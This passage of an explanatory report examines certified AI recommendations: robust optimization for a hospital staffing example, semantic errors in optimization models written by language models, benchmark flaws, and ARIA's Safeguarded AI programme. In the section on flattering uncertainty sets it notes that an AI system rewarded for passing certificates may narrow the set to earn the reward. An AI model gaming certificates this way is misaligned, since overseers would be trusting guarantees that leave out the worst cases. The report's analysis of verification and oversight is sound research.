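where π and π₀ are the probabilities that the trained and original models give to an answer, and β is a positive constant. The loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), which falls as m rises.

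A model's users may have different preferences from the people who supplied its training data. Distributionally robust training therefore minimizes the worst expected loss over an ambiguity set around the recorded choices. Suppose 80 percent of the choices come from a group with an average loss of 0.3 and 20 percent from a group with an average loss of 1.2. The overall average is 0.48. If only the mix of the groups can change, the worst mix in a Kullback-Leibler ball of radius 0.087 gives the smaller group a weight of 38 percent, which raises the average loss to 0.64. If any mix is possible, the worst case is the smaller group's loss of 1.2, and training concentrates on that group, as in the worst-group method for classifiers. Ramesh and co-authors applied this idea in 2024 to survey answers from different countries and reported better results for the groups that had done worst.

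The right ambiguity set depends on why some losses are high. Giving high-loss choices more weight helps if they come from a smaller group with different preferences, but if they are recording errors, it makes the model learn more from the errors. A developer who suspects errors needs to give implausible choices less weight, but can't tell from the losses alone which explanation is right.

The worst-case loss in the example applies only to the training data. To certify the loss for new users, the developer would need to allow for sampling error and have a reason to believe that those users' preferences lie in the set. Even then, the certificate would bound how poorly the model matches people's choices, not how often its answers are false. If raters in every group prefer a fluent but wrong explanation to a correct one, protecting the worst group trains the model to give everyone the wrong explanation.

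## What can a person conclude from an AI's certified recommendation?

Suppose a hospital asks an AI system how to staff an assessment ward between 6 and 10 pm. The system recommends three nurses and certifies that no patient will wait more than 20 minutes for a first examination. In its model, each nurse examines 4 patients an hour, and 10 patients arrive each hour at even intervals. The uncertainty set allows up to 4 extra patients in any hour, but no more than 8 over the evening.

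This bound is easy to verify. Three nurses examine 12 patients an hour. An hour with 4 extra arrivals brings 14 patients and leaves 2 waiting, and two such hours in a row leave 4. After that, no more extra patients come, and the nurses shorten the queue by 2 patients an hour. So at most 4 people wait at once, and the nurses need 20 minutes to examine them. For a real rota with hundreds of variables, a dual proof replaces this argument.

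To rely on the 20 minutes, the hospital has to accept four claims:

| Claim | Who can check it | How | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bound follows from the written model | Anyone who has the model and the dual proof | Arithmetic | Usually seconds of computing |
| The written model matches the ward | Someone who knows the ward, together with someone who can read the model | Going through the model line by line and trying cases | Hours to weeks of expert time |
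| The set contains what will happen | Nobody in advance, though staff and records can show that it is too small | Comparing it with past evenings, then with new ones | Good records, and years of waiting for rare events |
| The objective measures what the hospital wants | Patients, staff and managers | Measuring results that the objective leaves out | Follow-up studies, and agreement among people with different priorities |

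A dual proof shows only that the bound follows from the model. A person can check it without understanding how the AI found the plan or trusting the AI. In *Safeguarded AI*, the plan of a British research programme, Ammann proposes the same division of work, with AI systems doing the hard search and a small, trusted program checking the result.

The ward's manager can conclude from a valid proof that nobody will wait more than 20 minutes if the ward works as modelled and the arrivals stay within the set. But suppose the model omits the nurses' half-hour breaks, and two nurses take theirs during a two-hour surge. The ward then examines 4 fewer patients, 8 people are waiting at the end, and the last of them waits at least 40 minutes. If the model is right but a bus accident brings all 8 extra patients in one hour, 6 people are waiting at the end of that hour and the wait reaches 30 minutes.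 The certificate would also hold if the nurses kept every wait short by rushing the examinations, even though the patients would be worse off.

### Models that run but describe another problem

Hospitals rarely employ people who write optimization models, so a language model may well write this one from a description of the ward. *SemOPT* (2026) distinguishes syntactic errors from semantic errors. With a syntactic error, the program crashes or the solver finds no feasible solution, so the user notices. With a semantic error, such as the missing breaks, the program runs but solves a different problem. The catalogue of semantic errors in *OptArgus* (2026) includes missing default business rules, which everyone in a workplace knows but nobody writes down. It also lists inequalities that point the wrong way and constraints that are too weak.

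Semantic errors can be far more common than crashes. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026), a survey, reports results from ReLoop, a method for testing generated models. On problems that combine several requirements, the solver found a feasible solution for 91.1 percent of the programs written by DeepSeek-V3.2, but only 0.5 percent modelled the problem correctly. Developers often feed the solver's error messages back to the language model. According to the survey, this feedback addresses only coding errors, which make up 21 to 31 percent of failures.

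ReLoop looks for missing constraints by changing a number, such as a capacity, and checking whether the optimal value changes. This raised the share of correct optimization models from 22.6 to 31.1 percent for Claude Opus. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) points out that the tester must know which number in the program is the capacity, and proposes that the language model list every number and its meaning before writing any code. Such tests can still miss what the description leaves out. In the ward's model, removing a nurse changes the certified wait, as it should, but the test can't check the breaks because the program contains no number for them.

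Newer language models also omit constraints. *FrontierOR* (2026) sorted the errors that several models made on large problems. Wrongly specified constraints, including missing capacity limits, were the largest category for Claude Opus 4.6, at 39.1 percent of its errors. For Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5, programming mistakes were the largest category, at 34.6 and 32.0 percent. These percentages are shares of each model's errors, so they don't show how often each model was wrong.

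A manager who wants to check the model will probably read the formulas rather than the program, which helps only if both describe the same problem. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ORSMT*, developed a way to test whether they do. Their method searches for a decision that the formulas allow and the program forbids, or the reverse, and for two decisions that the formulas and the program rank differently. For linear models, it can often find such a case or prove that none exists.

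Across 3,034 problems and six sizes of language model, Zhang and colleagues confirmed that the formulas and the program matched in only 43.2 percent of outputs. The rest were either proven mismatches or cases the method could not decide. Automatic repair raised the share of matches to 88.2 percent, but only 40.2 percent of all outputs both matched and had the correct answer, so more than half of the matching outputs had a wrong answer. Making the formulas and the program agree is much easier than making them fit the description. In the ward example, they could match even if both omitted the breaks.

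### Errors in the answer keys

Some of those answers marked wrong may be right, because the benchmarks contain errors too. For *A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets LLMs* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2025), 11 experts examined seven benchmarks, and at least three experts confirmed each error. At least 8 percent of the problems were faulty in the best benchmark, and at least 54 percent in IndustryOR, a set of 100 problems from industry. Some descriptions were illogical or left parameters unclear, and some answer keys were wrong. On the corrected problems, GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, solved 38 percent of IndustryOR and 74 percent of an easier set when given a plain request.

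*OptiMind* (2025) reports a separate audit that found errors in 50 percent of the IndustryOR problems and 41 percent of another set. Professors and doctoral students took a month to correct three benchmarks, going over each one four times. The problems are short, self-contained exercises that other researchers had already published as correct. Checking a model against a real ward is likely to be harder, because much of what the model should contain has not been written down.

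Language models may do much better on some tests because the problem descriptions are complete. *Performance of LLMs on Stochastic Modeling Operations Research Problems* (2025) concludes that language models could automate this kind of modelling at a level comparable with human experts. But that evaluation used homework, exam and simulation problems, and an exam question normally states everything the student needs. *NLData2Opt* (2026) is closer to office work because it keeps the data separate from the description and adds irrelevant but misleading columns. *Right Answers, Costly Models* (2026) describes a benchmark made by converting 223 industrial models back into text, with experts checking that nothing was lost.

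Most researchers score an optimization model by comparing only its optimal value with the answer key, but two different models can have the same optimum, so a wrong model can pass. Talebi (2025), in *Large Language Model-Based Automatic Formulation for Stochastic Optimization Models*, instead gives ChatGPT partial credit for each part of the model it gets right. Partial credit helps measure progress, but a model missing one constraint can score well and still produce a worthless certificate.

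### Robust models written by language models

With a robust model, someone must also turn the uncertain problem into a robust counterpart that a solver can handle. Bertsimas and Margaritis (2025), in *Robust and Adaptive Optimization under a Large Language Model Lens*, gave ChatGPT 3.5 the rules for doing this and tested it on small problems. They report few or no errors on simple problems and show some mistakes on others. In one case, ChatGPT got a sign wrong while rearranging a constraint. In another, it had to protect against errors that lie in both a ball and a box, but it used the rule for adding the two sets. That rule produces a larger set, so the certificate would hold but the plan would be needlessly cautious.

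One of the examples they present as a success contains an error they don't mention. The user asked for a ball around the coefficients of one constraint and a box around those of another. ChatGPT wrote this down correctly but swapped the two sets when it derived the robust counterpart. If a plan uses equal amounts of all four products, the constraint that should have had the box gets only half the safety margin the user requested. Bertsimas has co-written a textbook on robust optimization, so even specialists can overlook such an error when the result looks plausible.

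Another example contains two errors, only one of which a solver would detect. ChatGPT made up data for a diet problem with a budget of 50, but meeting the nutritional requirements costs at least 110, so a solver would immediately report that no solution exists. The program also leaves out the radius of the uncertainty set, which has the effect of setting it to 1, whatever radius the user had in mind.

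In *Automated Reformulation of Robust Optimization via Memory-Augmented Large Language Models*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) built the first benchmark for this step. They tested models newer than ChatGPT 3.5, which is long out of date, on linear problems with box, budget and polyhedral sets. They also had a language model study its failed attempts and write itself a short list of notes. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

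| Test problems | Without notes | With notes |
|---|---|---|
| 64 random problems with 2 to 5 variables | 87.5 | 97.4 |
| 32 problems designed around known failures | 70.8 | 94.8 |
| 32 random problems with 6 or 7 variables | 76.0 | 85.4 |

On the random problems with 2 to 5 variables, GPT-5.4 scored 90.6 percent without the notes and 96.9 percent with them. Chen and colleagues chose inexpensive models, so stronger ones may do better. But accuracy dropped when the problems had just two or three more variables, and a hospital rota has hundreds. On 32 problems described in ordinary language, the best method solved 81.3 percent. Those descriptions fully specify the uncertainty set, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a language model can choose a sensible one.

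A dual proof can catch the dangerous errors in this step, provided the checker starts from the set the user asked for rather than the derived counterpart. In the example with the exchanged sets, the checker would require proof that the plan withstands every error in the box. Numbers that only prove protection against the ball would fail, unless the plan had enough slack. The check wouldn't detect needless caution, because an overcautious plan still satisfies the constraint.

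### Choosing a flattering set

Whoever picks the uncertainty set can decide how good the certificate looks, even when the model is faithful and the proof is valid. The four certificates in this table are all correct and are for the same three nurses.

| Extra patients the set allows | Certified longest wait |
|---|---|
| Up to 4 an hour, at most 8 an evening | 20 minutes |
| The same, but never in two consecutive hours | 10 minutes |
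| Up to 4 an hour, at most 4 an evening | 10 minutes |
| Up to 2 an hour | No wait |

In the second row, the set leaves out the case in which the plan does worst. Someone who sees the plan before choosing the set can always look for a way to exclude that case, and the assumption that excludes it here, "surges don't last two hours", sounds reasonable.

The supplier can do the same with an ambiguity set through the choice of reference distribution. Suppose the hospital wants a bound on the average wait, and each extra patient in an evening can raise that average by at most 2 minutes. With a Wasserstein ball of radius 3 patients, the bound is then the average in the records plus 6 minutes. If that average is 5 minutes in summer and 14 in winter, the supplier can certify 11 minutes from the summer records or 20 from the winter records with the same radius. A reader who compares only the radii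 of the two certificates won't notice the difference.

A certificate can mislead without anyone intending it to. If a manager asks for several certificates and keeps the one with the shortest wait, the optimizer's curse favours the uncertainty set that leaves out the most. If developers reward an AI system for certificates that pass the check, narrowing the set may be the easiest way to earn the reward. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, argues that proofs are much harder to game than tests because a proof has to cover all cases. That is a good reason to train AI systems with proofs, but only if the AI system can't choose which cases the proof has to cover.

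One remedy is for someone else to choose the uncertainty set before the AI system proposes a plan. The hospital could specify the surges every plan must withstand, then compare suppliers' plans on equal terms. This requires someone who knows the ward and has no stake in the plan. If that person sets the limits too high, no affordable plan will pass. Suppliers who know the set may also submit plans that only just pass and do badly slightly outside it, so the hospital should ask how fast the wait grows beyond the set.

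The supplier could also report the smallest uncertainty set at which the recommendation fails. Suppose the hospital can accept waits of up to 30 minutes, or 6 people in the queue. If surges are limited to two hours, the plan fails once each hour can bring more than 5 extra patients. If surges bring 4 extra patients an hour and can last all evening, the plan withstands three surge hours in a row but not four. A senior nurse can judge whether such evenings occur without knowing any optimization, and can confirm each failure with a few lines of arithmetic. Because the set can grow through larger surges or longer ones, a supplier who reports only one of these limits can still choose which. Both limits also depend on the estimate at the centre of the set, here 10 patients an hour, as in the dispute over info-gap theory.

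If the hospital writes down the bound and the set in advance, it can check them against later outcomes without relying on the supplier. Suppose the proof is valid but a wait exceeds 20 minutes. As with the grid operator's schedule, the model was wrong if the arrivals were inside the set, and the set was too small if they were outside it. The run-time monitoring proposed in Ammann's programme would automate part of this check by comparing new observations with the model and reporting anomalies as they appear.

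Evidence from good outcomes accumulates slowly. If 100 independent evenings all fall inside the set, the hospital can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that fewer than 3 percent of such evenings fall outside it. A hundred summer evenings also provide little evidence about a winter with influenza. Waiting times don't measure the quality of the examinations, so the hospital would have to follow up on the patients as well.

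### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes certificates for AI systems in general, including ones much more powerful than a staffing program. A world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then provides a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification in the world model, such as a proof or a reliable upper bound on the probability of a violation. For the ward, the world model would contain the nurses' working pattern and the possible surges, and the specification would be the 20-minute limit.

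The proposal allows a set of world models instead of a single one, much as robust optimization uses a set of parameter values. However, it sets a demanding standard for the world model, which should cover all future effects of the system that are relevant to the specification and, where feasible, overestimate them. The guarantee is therefore only as good as the world model, which critics consider the weak part of the proposal.

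Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules from which a program could derive what will happen. Even with such rules, he thinks it would be very difficult to get models and initial data accurate enough to prove strong guarantees about the real world. Similarly, Hatfield-Dodds says in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that proposals that depend on modelling biology would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and notes that about 40 percent of human RNA is still unknown. He supports using AI to write verified software, but doesn't regard it as a substitute for work on AI safety.

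Dalrymple and colleagues reply in part that the world model doesn't have to be complete. How much detail it needs depends on the specification and on how people use the system. For the ward, the certificate needs an upper limit on arrivals but not a model of why people fall ill. A modeller who doesn't know enough to set that limit exactly can overestimate it to be cautious.

But allowing for more possibilities weakens the guarantee. If any number of patients might arrive, no staffing plan can guarantee any waiting time. A useful guarantee needs a limit on the possibilities that is both trustworthy and reasonably tight, and such limits are much easier to find in some subjects than in others. Hospital records help to set a limit on arrivals for an ordinary evening. For a new molecule's effects on the human body, or for how millions of people will react to an AI system's advice, a trustworthy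 limit may be so loose that it permits a catastrophe. The critics' objection is strongest in such cases, which are also ones where people would most want a guarantee.

Advocates can also point to progress in verification. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes an automated method that examined a neural network trained to add numbers, wrote a Python program to do the same, and proved that the program adds all numbers correctly. He wants a law against artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, and compares it to the rules for medicines. The addition proof is a real achievement, but it doesn't answer the critics' objection, because arithmetic is one of the few subjects with an exact and complete model. Medicines aren't a close parallel either, because their safety bounds come largely from trials on samples of patients, not from a proof about a model of the body.

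### The state of the ARIA programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, has supported this line of work since mid-2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme. The programme was originally meant to show that advanced AI can do valuable work in critical industries under mathematical guarantees. Its organizers hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does.

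Both the methods and the goal have since changed. In November 2025, ARIA explained that it had stopped selecting a team to develop specialized machine learning systems because general AI models had improved faster than Dalrymple expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million for this work to the programme's open-source tools for modelling and proof. Dalrymple has since become a technical adviser, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. In the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann, the new director, writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity.

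A project by DARPA, the American military's research agency, provides a precedent for this. Its verified software components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Ammann notes that the effort required for proofs has grown quickly with the size of the software, and expects AI to change that. She starts with cybersecurity because the threat is urgent and there is potential for progress. The world model is also less of a problem there, since a program's text already describes exactly what the program should do, though the hardware and the people using it have no such exact description.

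Ammann acknowledges that if proofs become easy to produce, the remaining risk lies in the specifications and assumptions. The programme therefore also funds tools that help people find hidden assumptions and counterexamples, and research on how those affected can agree on acceptable risks. The possible later applications she lists include planning tools with checkable guarantees for energy grids, supply chains, and healthcare delivery and triage, which is close to the ward's staffing plan. Proposals for the current funding round are due by October 31, 2026, and later ones go into the next quarterly round. ARIA expects to fund a few projects and may fund none in a given round. The programme is due to end in late 2027, and Ammann expects that if it succeeds, others will build its most important applications afterwards.
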